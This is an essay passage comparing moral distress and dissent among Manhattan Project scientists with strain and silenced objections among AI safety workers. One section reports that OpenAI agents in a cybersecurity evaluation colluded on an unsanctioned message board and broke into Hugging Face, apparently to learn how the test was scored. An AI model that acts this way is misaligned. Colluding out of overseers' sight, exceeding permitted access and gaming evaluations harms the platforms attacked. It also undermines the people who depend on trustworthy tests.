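Leadership affected whether scientists argued over using the bomb, but the director did not have to share their doubts. Arthur Compton, director of the Met Lab in Chicago, favoured using it, yet senior scientists there, including James Franck and Leo Szilard, had decided to object. Los Alamos had Niels Bohr, whom Wilson regarded as close to the conscience of the project. Bohr had already urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider sharing the technology openly with all nations, including the Soviet Union, and Churchill had angrily rejected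 the idea. But Bohr's main concern was the world after the war, and a physicist could share that concern and still want to finish the bomb. Oppenheimer could also answer the question raised at Wilson's meeting persuasively on the spot. Staff may find it harder to argue with a leader who attends their meeting and shares their worries than with one who bans it.

Byers mentions the conjecture that Franck's group, several of them Europeans, trusted governments less than Americans such as Compton did. That may help explain the quarrel within Chicago, but not the difference between the sites, because Los Alamos also had many Europeans, including Fermi, Segrè, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller.

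Comparing Chicago with Los Alamos cannot separate these explanations, because the two laboratories differed in several of these respects at once. They may also have differed in who chose to work there. Some physicists moved from Chicago to Los Alamos in 1944 to help finish the weapon, and those who stayed could oppose its use without having to stop building it. The comparison can still count against an explanation that would predict the opposite difference, as the Army's limit on meetings does. It measures how much people said, which is an uncertain guide to how they felt.

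The later history of Los Alamos gives a little support to the workload and absorption explanations. Scientists there who had been quiet in the spring of 1945 organised once the deadline had passed, and by November they had formed the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. But by then the bomb was no longer secret and had destroyed two cities, which could also explain why they organised.

### Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki

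Many of those who watched the Trinity test on 16 July first felt relief. Slashdot reprints several witnesses' recollections, including General Thomas Farrell's account of Oppenheimer holding on to a post to steady himself and then relaxing. Oppenheimer remembered that a few people laughed and a few cried. George Kistiakowsky, who was in charge of the explosives, thought that the last man would see what they had just seen in the final millisecond of the earth's existence. In recollections published by Harvard University (2025), the physicist Otto Frisch compared the sound to heavy traffic very far away and said he could still hear it.

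Wilson wrote that he "exulted" with his colleagues, and in the same passage he described the explosion's grandeur and its implied horror. He thought it had made real what had been theoretical, though in a different way for each of them. But in *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman remembered his friend moping and saying that they had made a terrible thing, while everyone else held parties and Feynman sat on a jeep playing the drums. Both memories could be accurate, since Wilson may have exulted in the desert at dawn and moped after he got home.

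Bethe, who led the theoretical division, described a similar sequence in the documentary *The Day after Trinity*. The first reaction was fulfilment that the work of so many years had contributed to the war. The second was shock, and the question "What have we done?" The third was that nobody should do it again.

Success was therefore one trigger of distress. The goal of building the bomb had held the physicists' attention while they were solving problems, and once they met it, it no longer did. The deaths at Hiroshima were another trigger. Frisch recalled in his memoirs that he felt uneasy to the point of nausea when friends rushed to book tables at a Santa Fe hotel to celebrate. He understood their pleasure in the success of their work, but it seemed ghoulish to him to celebrate the sudden death of a hundred thousand people. The mood darkened after Nagasaki. Alice Kimball Smith, a historian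 whose husband worked at Los Alamos, wrote that revulsion grew there as the days passed, even among people who believed that ending the war justified the bombing.

Wilson later wrote that he felt betrayed when the United States used the bomb on Japan without discussion or a peaceful demonstration. His reaction resembles Jonathan Shay's version of moral injury, but it also depended on what he had expected. He had left his own meeting believing that they were building something to demonstrate. A colleague who had always assumed the target would be a city might have felt horror or guilt at the news, but would have had less reason to feel betrayed.

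### Builders who felt little or no regret

Many people who built the bomb did not regret it. Leona Marshall Libby, a physicist who helped build the first reactor in Chicago and later worked at Hanford, told the oral historian S. L. Sanger that she had no regrets. Her brother was a Marine on Okinawa, and her brother-in-law commanded a minesweeper due to enter a Japanese harbour. She was sure they would not have survived an invasion.

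American commanders had planned the invasion for 1 November 1945 and expected massive loss of life. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study that Byers quotes, later concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of the year even without the bombs or an invasion. Historians still argue about whether it would have. Libby could not have read the survey in August 1945, and given what people knew then, it was reasonable for them to think the bomb had saved their relatives' lives.

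Others thought that the bomb would prevent future wars. The Los Alamos physicist Luis Alvarez flew in an observation plane on the Hiroshima mission and wrote to his four-year-old son on the way back. He told the boy that he regretted helping to kill and maim thousands of civilians that morning, but that the hope that such a terrible weapon would bring countries together tempered his regret. Wilson's meeting had reached much the same conclusion a few months earlier, but Wilson took less comfort in it than Alvarez did.

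Compton's confidence came from his trust in the United States. He once asked General Groves whether he would put the country's welfare above that of mankind. Groves answered that mankind came first, but challenged Compton to name an agency through which one could do more for mankind than through the United States. Compton admired the reply enough to print it in his memoirs. In a 1946 essay, he proposed a world police force with an air fleet carrying atomic bombs, and called it a duty to set one up quickly, while the American monopoly lasted. Franck's group feared the monopoly would hurt the chance of an international agreement, while Compton saw it as a God-given opportunity.

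In *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, delivered to his colleagues on 2 November 1945, Oppenheimer made no apology, though his later remorse is famous. He argued that the bomb had been inevitable and that scientists must extend people's understanding and control of nature, and he called for new ways to govern atomic energy.

A builder who sincerely thinks the work is right has no moral distress to suppress, so calm alone is not a sign of suppressed distress. Libby and Compton had both worked in Chicago, where the most objections came from, so working there did not lead everyone to object. Nobody surveyed the project's scientists about this, so we don't know how many felt as Libby and Compton did.

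### A survey of people who work on very large risks

The closest thing to a questionnaire for people who worry about AI is a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, the founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, and his team. He presented it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45, and most had been in their field for less than ten years.

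| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for the job | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| Had at least considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

The median respondent picked six difficulties from a list, and 52 per cent thought their difficulties harmed their productivity at least moderately. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

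People have since wrongly cited these figures as coming from a survey of AI safety workers. Greenberg's team surveyed people working on several causes, including animal welfare and building the effective altruism movement. The respondents were not a sample of people who build frontier models, and the 56 per cent who feel guilty could include people who investigate chicken farms. The sample is also small. Even if it had been random, the figure of 45 per cent who had considered cutting back or leaving would have a margin of error of roughly 9 to 13 percentage points. People who find their work upsetting are also probably more likely to finish a survey about that distress.

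The guilt may also differ in kind. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, described guilt about doing too little good, the feeling that every hour of board games or holiday is an hour not spent reducing a risk. A builder's guilt, such as Frisch's friends might have felt after their dinner in Santa Fe, is about having contributed to a harm. An employer could ease the guilt about rest by insisting on holidays, but holidays would do little for a researcher who thinks the product is dangerous.

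Young academics report similar strain, which is one objection to reading much into the survey. In one study, 51 per cent of early-career academics had considered leaving because of work-related mental health problems, which is within the margin of error of Greenberg's 45 per cent. Long hours, competition for status and weak boundaries between work and home could account for both figures, even if worry about human extinction played no part. People in the field have reason to take this explanation seriously because it is less flattering to them.

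The reply was that academia has low pay, too many PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in a well-funded field are under as much strain, something else must be adding to it, and fear of catastrophe is an obvious candidate. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bene questioned whether jobs in AI safety are so secure. Organisers of training programmes expected to offer between 2,000 and 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, while dedicated AI safety organisations had, by one estimate, about 1,100 full-time posts in 2025. Many fellowships last only a few months, after which people have to apply for something else.

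Bene's explanation, insecure work, seems right for people starting a career in AI safety. It is less convincing for permanent staff at frontier labs, who have good salaries and often shares. If they reported as much guilt and as many thoughts of leaving as the newcomers, insecure work would be a poor explanation, but Greenberg's survey does not separate the two groups.

The podcast does describe how the feeling develops. Therapists who treat people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) told Rodriguez that some of their patients begin with a kind of high, because they have learned something important and have a chance to act on it. Later they may settle into a low-grade state of emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling unable to stop working. Greenberg warned that a standard technique in cognitive behavioural therapy, asking anxious patients to weigh the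 evidence for their fear, tends to fail with these people. They have usually done so already and concluded that the danger is real.

### Strain at the AI Security Institute and the labs

The *Financial Times* reported on 22 September 2026 that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had taken leave or received professional counselling because of psychological difficulties. According to a Korean news summary of the story, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"; 이, 2026), four people familiar with the cases blamed the intense testing before each new model's release and the technology itself, which was improving rapidly and spreading faster than the staff had expected.

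Heavy work seems to have kept doubts away at Los Alamos, but it went together with distress at the institute. This may be because the work drew attention to different things. Wilson's physicists spent their long days on detectors and cables, and could forget what the bomb was for. A safety tester spends her days finding out what harm people could do with a model, so the harder she works, the more of the danger she sees. She is also not strictly a builder, and may have little power over whether the company goes ahead. If so, her position is much like that of Jameton's nurses.

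This is a guess from one news story, and the institute's staff may simply have been exhausted. Overwork certainly drives some people out of the AI industry without any moral problem. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider, lists several such people. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, resigned because of chronic stress and poor health, saying she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life. Fidji Simo of OpenAI and Greg Yang of xAI moved to advisory roles because of chronic illness. Anyone counting departures from AI companies as signs of moral distress would have to exclude these three.

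Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, is a clearer case of worry about the technology. He resigned in September 2026 with a series of posts, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." (quoted in Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). He then told the BBC that those who remained were frightened too, according to *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (The News International, 2026). *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) also described growing alarm inside the industry.

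Coxon had worked at two of the leading labs, so he was well placed to know what colleagues said in private. But he was also trying to persuade the public, and he had probably talked most to people who shared his fears. The fear he reported was also not necessarily moral distress, since some of those colleagues may have thought that staying was the right way to reduce the risk.

Outsiders cannot tell how many builders are distressed by counting who speaks up at work. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported on a study in which AI workers with safety concerns kept quiet for fear of damaging their reputations. When nobody raises concerns in a meeting, a manager may conclude that nobody is worried, and each worried worker may conclude that nobody else is. Something similar could have happened at Los Alamos, where Wilson thought that people were not considering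 leaving and may not have known how many others were thinking the same.

### The break-in of July 2026

Until 2026, most of what AI researchers feared had not yet happened. In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when they were supposed to be taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

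Such an event could affect a builder somewhat as Trinity affected Wilson, by making a theoretical danger real. The harm was tiny compared with the catastrophe people fear, but a researcher who had worried for years that AI systems might work together against their instructions could now read about a case in which they had. If she worked at OpenAI, the models were her employer's. She might feel guilty about having approved the evaluation, when before she had only dreaded the future.

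There is little direct evidence that the break-in affected people in this way. Coxon's resignation and the *Financial Times* story both came within about three months of it, but so did new, more capable models, which the newspaper's sources did mention. A lab could have measured any change by giving its staff an anonymous questionnaire in June and again in August.

The event could also have relieved some distress. A researcher whose forecast had gone unheard could now point to records of what the agents had done. If her managers tightened controls in response, they would have reduced the obstacle that turned her concern into moral distress. However, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reported in October that three dismissed researchers believed their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and from working with independent experts.

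## Objecting inside the project

Staff who speak up still have to get their objection to someone who can act on it. In June and July 1945, scientists at the Met Lab wrote a report and a petition against bombing Japan without warning, and 150 of them voted in a poll on how to use the bomb. All of this went up through official channels, but there is no sign that President Truman saw any of it before Hiroshima.

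### The Franck Report

On 1 June, before the scientists began to write, the Interim Committee made a recommendation that ruled out a warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton briefed the Met Lab's staff the next day, and the physicist James Franck then chaired a committee of seven that finished its report on 11 June. Franck's committee was therefore asking the government to reverse a recommendation, whether or not its members knew this.

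In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) said they had no authority on national or international policy. But they felt a duty to speak because their five years on the project had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of the world knew nothing about.

They argued first that the United States could not keep its secret for long. The British knew the basic science, the French could catch up, and the Russians had understood the essentials in 1940. America could not control the world's uranium either, because Czechoslovakia had old deposits and the Soviet Union probably had large ones. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Trinity.

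An arms race would follow, and having more bombs than the enemy would not make America safe. A country that feared being outgunned might strike first, perhaps with bombs it had already hidden in American cities. The only protection they could think of, apart from an international agreement, was to spread the country's industry and people so thinly that no 500 square miles was worth attacking. (They worked in a hurry, and gave the area of the United States as six million square miles, about twice the real figure.)

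Franck and his colleagues thought the arms race would begin by the morning after America first revealed the bomb, even if it did so harmlessly. Their case for a demonstration therefore rested on trust. Other governments would hardly believe a country that secretly built such a weapon, used it without warning and then proposed to ban it. If America instead exploded a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of United Nations representatives, it could offer to renounce the weapon and help supervise a ban. The group did not rule out bombing Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

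This advice was for readers who believed that international control was possible. For those who thought it hopeless, the report advised against even a demonstration. If a race was inevitable, America should delay it and keep its rivals uncertain during the five or six years it needed to build a substantial stockpile. The report considered a surprise attack on Japan a mistake on either assumption. Its advice to maintain secrecy is hard to reconcile with its claim that the secret would not keep, and it acknowledged that leaks might start the race anyway and that continued secrecy might make other nations suspicious.

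For international control, they suggested rationing uranium ore so that no country could separate enough material for a bomb. If countries trusted each other more, an agreement could allow unlimited mining but account for every pound. Either plan would need inspectors, because no nation could risk its existence by relying on another's signed promise.

The Franck Report argues almost entirely from consequences for the United States. It even describes one of its arguments as holding "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". It compares the bomb to poison gas, which America had stockpiled and not used, but mainly to show that the public might oppose using the bomb too. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that Army censors later removed a sentence that came closer to a moral judgement. Even that sentence was about how America would look. It expressed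 a fear that early, unannounced use might make other nations see the country as "a nascent Germany", although Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

The report's writers felt more strongly than its text showed. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, cried as he told his family about his war work when the news of Hiroshima came. His son recalled this in a comment on an article by Kutchesfahani (2020), *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, and added that it was the only time he saw his father cry. The historian Alice Kimball Smith, whom Gest quotes in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, wrote that the report's writers personally found the moral argument convincing. They presumably expected officials to pay more attention to the risk of an arms race.

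The report has a serious gap in its treatment of the war itself. It expresses doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's will, since ordinary bombing was already burning down its cities. But it gives no estimate of how many people would die if the war went on, which a war secretary would have wanted.

### The Scientific Panel's reply

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Compton went with him and attached a letter in which he pointed out that the report did not mention the lives that using the bomb might save. They left it with George Harrison, Stimson's assistant. The question of a demonstration then went to the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel. Compton was one of its four members, along with Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence.

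The Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee replied within days in its *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945). Its members advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the work before using the bomb, and reported that their scientific colleagues disagreed about the bomb's first use. The members themselves could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also said they had no special competence in political, social or military problems.

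Franck's group wanted a demonstration for other governments, to make a later agreement possible, while the panel mainly considered whether one would make Japan surrender. An explosion on an island could easily have failed to end the war but still helped with the agreement. The panel gave Franck's concern one sentence, noting that some colleagues feared using the bomb would weaken America's position in later negotiations. It then sided, without explaining why, with those who believed military use would improve international prospects.

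*The Franck Report and Its Critics* recounts that the Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June. The committee confirmed that the target should be a war plant surrounded by other buildings and that there should be no warning. It reduced the advice about informing allies to a suggestion that Truman mention a new weapon when he went to Berlin in July.

The committee already knew, without the scientists telling it, that the bomb was frightening. Stimson, its chairman, had warned the members that the bomb might become "a Frankenstein which would eat us up", according to the Nuclear Museum. He shared much of Franck's fear about the future but thought that a great shock would end the war and save lives.

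### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard had signed the Franck Report, but he also wanted to put the moral case to the president. He and two colleagues had already tried an informal approach in May, when they visited James Byrnes, Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, who seemed to Szilard more interested in how the bomb might impress the Russians. Then the Army suddenly stopped telephone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos, and Szilard guessed a test was close. He no longer expected to change the government's mind, but he thought the scientists should at least go on record against bombing Japanese cities "on moral grounds".

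Szilard (1945) wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* that the original reason for the work had gone. The scientists had feared a German atomic bomb, and Germany had lost. He warned that a nation that used the new weapon for destruction might bear responsibility for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". America's lead gave it an "obligation of restraint", he argued, and breaking that obligation would weaken its moral position in the world's eyes "and in our own eyes". The Franck Report warned about losing the trust of other nations, but it has nothing like that last phrase, which reflects Szilard's added worry about what the signers would think of themselves.

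But Szilard's petition was less absolute than this language suggests. Colleagues had objected to an earlier draft, and the final version of 17 July conceded that atomic attacks might be effective and that America might be forced to make them. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to weigh his moral responsibilities even then. The Allies published terms at Potsdam on 26 July, and Japan did not accept them. A defender of the bombing could argue that this met Szilard's first condition. Szilard could have replied that the terms left the emperor's future unclear and did not mention the bomb.

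About 70 people at the Met Lab signed Szilard's petition. They included the physicist Eugene Wigner and the assistant director Walter Bartky, as well as junior chemists, research assistants, a technician and a woman whose job title was "computer". Of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and the doctor J. J. Nickson signed. It is unclear why Franck and the others did not. They may have disliked the petition's moral wording, or thought they had already made their case.

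Howard Gest, who had worked at Oak Ridge as a young chemist, looked for the documents decades later and counted at least 67 signatures from Oak Ridge on a differently worded petition. It asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction. A published history claims that the Army then stopped circulation at Oak Ridge and that Oppenheimer banned the petition at Los Alamos. Gest doubts that Oppenheimer banned it and thinks he only persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it.

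Colleagues pressed Szilard to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly gave it to Compton on 19 July. He asked that only someone authorised to open the president's mail should open the envelope. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it on to General Groves on 25 July. The same day, the War Department ordered the Air Force to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. Groves's office delivered the papers to Stimson's office on 1 August, and Harrison put them in a secret file. When Gest saw the envelope in the National Archives, somebody had torn it open roughly, and it had no receipt markings.

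Nichols's covering letter shows why the Army wanted scientists to use this route. He recommended forwarding the papers to Truman "with the proper comments" because this would help control scientists with political ideas and "confine their activities to proper channels". He did not present the channel as a way to change the decision. Groves, who regarded Szilard as a security risk, passed the papers on, but they did not reach Stimson's office until a week after Nichols wrote his letter.

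In May 1946 Gordon Arneson, an Army captain who had kept the Interim Committee's records, wrote down why the petition had gone no further than Stimson's office. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had had adequate opportunity to give their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the president was abroad. The second reason depends on treating the panel's members, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, as representatives of the people who disagreed with them. Arneson also described the petition as urging that the bomb not be used in the war at all, which left out its conditions.

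Truman probably would not have changed his mind if he had read Szilard's petition. He later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and decided that it would not be enough. At a press conference he compared the bomb to a bigger gun and said that using it was not a decision "that you had to worry about". Szilard said in 1960 that he had not thought the petition likely to affect events. He seems to have written it partly so that he would not have kept silent, and it served that purpose even though it reached no one.

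### The Chicago poll

While Szilard was collecting signatures, Compton asked the chemist Farrington Daniels to find out how the laboratory's scientists wanted to use the bomb. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) described giving the question to eight section chiefs, who showed it to some of the people in their groups. Each voter put the number of the option closest to their view in an envelope.

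| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
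| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Four different majorities can be made from these 150 votes.

| Options added | Votes | Share | What these voters have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 131 | 87% | They accept full military use, at least if Japan still refuses to surrender |
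| 2, 3 and 4 | 124 | 83% | They want a demonstration before, or instead of, full military use |
| 2 and 3 | 108 | 72% | They want a demonstration first, and accept full use if it fails |
| 1 and 2 | 92 | 61% | They accept some military use in Japan from the start |

Therefore, 87 per cent accepted some military use, and over 80 per cent wanted a demonstration first. The 108 people who chose option 2 or 3 belong to both groups. Quoting either figure alone hides the most common view, which was to demonstrate the bomb and use it fully only if Japan still refused to surrender.

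Nichols told Groves about the votes for options 1 and 2, which together made up 61 per cent, and concluded that the scientists' papers generally supported the present plans. But the plan was to bomb a city without warning, and only option 1, with 15 per cent, clearly allowed for that. Option 2 is harder to interpret because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a bomb over an empty bay or one on a naval base. Some of its 69 voters may have pictured something close to the bombing of Hiroshima, and others something close to the demonstration on a barren island that Franck proposed.

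The sampling was also unsystematic. Section chiefs chose whom to ask, Daniels did not poll the Argonne Laboratory, and about two thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. A scientist might have hesitated to pick option 5 on a ballot handed out by his boss.

The vote almost certainly took place on Thursday 12 July 1945, the date given in some versions of Daniels's memo. The usual transcription has "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July was a Wednesday, and the minutes of the Interim Committee (1945) for the following day are headed "Thursday, 19 July". The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books (2008) also places the poll before the Trinity test on 16 July. The earlier date means that people voted before anyone knew whether the bomb would work, when a demonstration could have been an embarrassing failure.

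### The 1949 report on the Super

By 1949 some of the scientists had official standing, which might have seemed to be all they lacked when they failed in 1945. Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, which Congress had created to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme. After the Soviet test in August 1949, several physicists and officials called for a crash programme to build the Super, the hydrogen bomb. The commission asked the committee for advice, and eight of its nine members met at the end of October, three months before Truman decided on the Super.

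In their report, dated 30 October, they gave the Super a better than even chance of success within five years if the country made a concerted effort. They recommended making more ordinary atomic weapons, but all eight thought it would be wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort on the Super at that time. They disagreed about how firmly to renounce it, so they attached two statements.

Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others signed the majority statement. They wrote that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide", because its power had no natural limit and using it would kill vast numbers of civilians, and that it "should never be produced". If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they argued, America could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. They thought that by holding back, America could set an example that put some limit on war.

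Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority statement, which called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". This was harsher than the majority's language, but the policy they proposed was more conditional. They wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They believed that existing instruments could detect a test, so a country that broke the pledge would have difficulty developing a working weapon in secret.

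These men were hard to dismiss as naive. Oppenheimer and Fermi had sat on the panel that saw no alternative to military use in 1945, and Conant had been on the Interim Committee. Glenn Seaborg, the absent member, had moved in the opposite direction. He had signed the Franck Report, but now wrote to Oppenheimer that, much as he deplored the prospect, he could not conclude that America should not build the Super.

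The commission's five members split three to two against a crash programme and sent their views to Truman in November along with the report. Truman then asked for advice from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. The three met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Gordon Arneson, who had once recorded the reasons for filing away Szilard's petition, was by then Acheson's adviser on atomic energy. By Arneson's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, was told they could, and said that in that case America had no choice. Truman announced the same day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

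Formal standing got the committee a hearing, but it was not Truman's only source of advice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a Soviet monopoly of the Super would be intolerable. Senator Brien McMahon, who led the congressional committee on atomic energy, lobbied hard for the weapon, as did Teller and Lawrence. A senator had revealed the issue on television in November, so Truman would have had to defend a refusal in public while the advisers' arguments stayed secret.

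The committee had also helped its opponents by judging that the weapon would probably work. If Americans could build it in five years, perhaps the Russians could too. The committee's best answer was that existing atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet Super, but this took some explaining, and Truman's question could be answered without it. Acheson, again by Arneson's account, had listened carefully to Oppenheimer but could not see how to persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

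Fermi and Rabi had a better answer to Acheson because their pledge did not rely on example alone. But only the two of them signed it, and nobody proposed it to Moscow. The pledge might well have failed, since Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, but the United States would have lost little by offering it. Some of the committee's members later helped with the weapon they had opposed.

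### AI staff who see risks but lack authority

Most AI staff who have an ethical concern are closer to the Met Lab's junior chemists than to Oppenheimer's committee. Alessia Vlasceanu, a doctoral researcher, interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The University of Manchester's September announcement, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), summarises her findings. The engineers could easily name problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to put in place. One thought all the concerns were valid but "none of them get raised".

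The study's name for this is "ethical awareness without ethical agency", which is very close to Jameton's definition of moral distress. Vlasceanu and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, trace it to five causes:

- Engineers who work far from the product's users have only a fragment of the responsibility.
- Companies hand ethics over to tools and checklists.
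- Managers reward speed over rigour.
- Commercial pressure gradually wears down people's motivation.
- Engineers have to make ethical judgements without the training for them.

The last cause, a lack of training in making ethical judgements, is in tension with the researchers' conclusion that more ethics training won't solve the problem because engineers already know and care. Without that training, some engineers may be unsure what is right, and training could help them. The two claims are compatible only if spotting a problem is easier than deciding what to do about it, which is plausible.

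Vlasceanu used grounded theory, in which the researcher develops categories from the interviews instead of testing a predetermined hypothesis. This method is better suited to finding out how an obstacle works than to measuring how common it is. The announcement doesn't give the number of interviews, and people who agree to talk about ethics are probably more concerned than their colleagues. The researchers plan a larger survey. They did not ask specifically about mass death or recruit only from frontier labs, so a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic may have more influence than the people interviewed, or face a larger version of the same problem.

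A concern can also change as people pass it on. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of a data engineer who notices that a pricing system adds neighbourhood data to customers' addresses, which indirectly brings race into the risk score. Her managers may ask her to run a statistical test for unequal impact, or refer the matter to the lawyers. The paper treats the first response as turning a worry about the design into a measurement task. Similarly, Franck's objection about trust between nations became a technical question about whether a demonstration would end the war.

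People who keep objecting may wear themselves out. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation by Micarah Malone-Gawu on bias in AI, describes "ethical fatigue". She interviewed nine practitioners, including data scientists, founders and consultants, although her table of participants lists ten. The interviews took place by video and lasted 45 to 75 minutes each. All the participants worked in the United States and had at least three years' experience. She found them through professional networks, LinkedIn and referrals from other participants.

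One of them described getting tired of raising fairness when "every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines" (KPIs are numerical performance targets). Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain, because colleagues expected them to speak for everyone who was not in the room. Malone-Gawu thinks that repeated conflict like this leads people to disengage, resign or rationalize. That would fit the crescendo effect described in nurses, but she did all her interviews within a month and did not track what people did afterward. The fatigue was also a side finding of her study, and the people who reported it were worried about discrimination.

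The Met Lab's scientists wrote most of their objections within about six weeks, but an AI practitioner may raise the same point every week for years, and each refusal makes the next attempt harder. As she objects less often, her manager could easily conclude that the problem has gone away.

### When an objection arrived in time

Szilard's most successful letter, which Einstein signed in 1939, bypassed official channels. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, presented it to the president in person that October. In 1945 Szilard gave his petition to Compton, and three of the people who handled it after that, Nichols, Groves and Harrison, did not want it to succeed. The 1939 request was also easier to grant, because Roosevelt only had to start something small, while Truman would have had to hold back a weapon that had cost about two billion dollars.

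Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy, got further than any of the Chicago scientists. He was the only member of the Interim Committee to dissent from using the bomb without warning. He resigned on 1 July 1945 and, according to Alice Kimball Smith, got an interview with Truman at the White House. Bard had rank, several weeks to spare, and the encouragement of the secretary of the navy, who had suggested the interview. But in Smith's account, he used the interview to argue that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary, and Truman assured him that he had considered the invasion carefully.

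Bard and the General Advisory Committee both reached the president before he gave the final order, and no opponent controlled their only route to him. The commission had also asked for the committee's views and had to pass them on. Franck's group had neither good timing nor a clear route, because its report arrived after the Interim Committee had made its recommendation and went to advisers who had helped shape that recommendation. These are only a few cases, and none of the objectors won. Good timing and a clear route seem necessary for a hearing, but Truman also needed an answer to the question that worried him. In 1945 that question was how to end the war, and in 1950 it was what the Russians would do.

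Employees at AI companies face the same problem of timing. According to a Brookings commentary, perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a risky model, because training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the company's leaders control the budget. The more a company has spent, the harder it becomes to object successfully. One of Malone-Gawu's participants described a workplace that had built "ethics gates" into its development process, making ethical review part of the normal work. A review during development can still change the product, and employees can raise objections without having to find a way to reach the person at the top.

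## Organising in public

In the summer of 1945 the scientists who objected to using the bomb had to go through officials, because everything they wanted to say was secret. After Hiroshima they could talk to reporters, clergymen and senators. Within three months they had a national organisation, and within a year they had helped defeat a War Department bill.

### The campaign of 1945 and 1946

Soon after Japan's surrender, scientists at Los Alamos tried official channels again. Robert Wilson drafted a statement for their new association, warning of an arms race and calling for international control of the bomb. Oppenheimer forwarded it to Washington, where the administration classified it. According to Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's *American Prometheus* (2005), Wilson then rewrote the statement and mailed it to the *New York Times*, which printed it. He knew he was breaking security rules.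 Oppenheimer had persuaded him earlier that year to finish the bomb, but this time Wilson acted without waiting for his approval.

Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and New York had formed associations too. At the start of November 1945 the groups combined as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It soon became the Federation of American Scientists and had about 3,000 members in early 1946.

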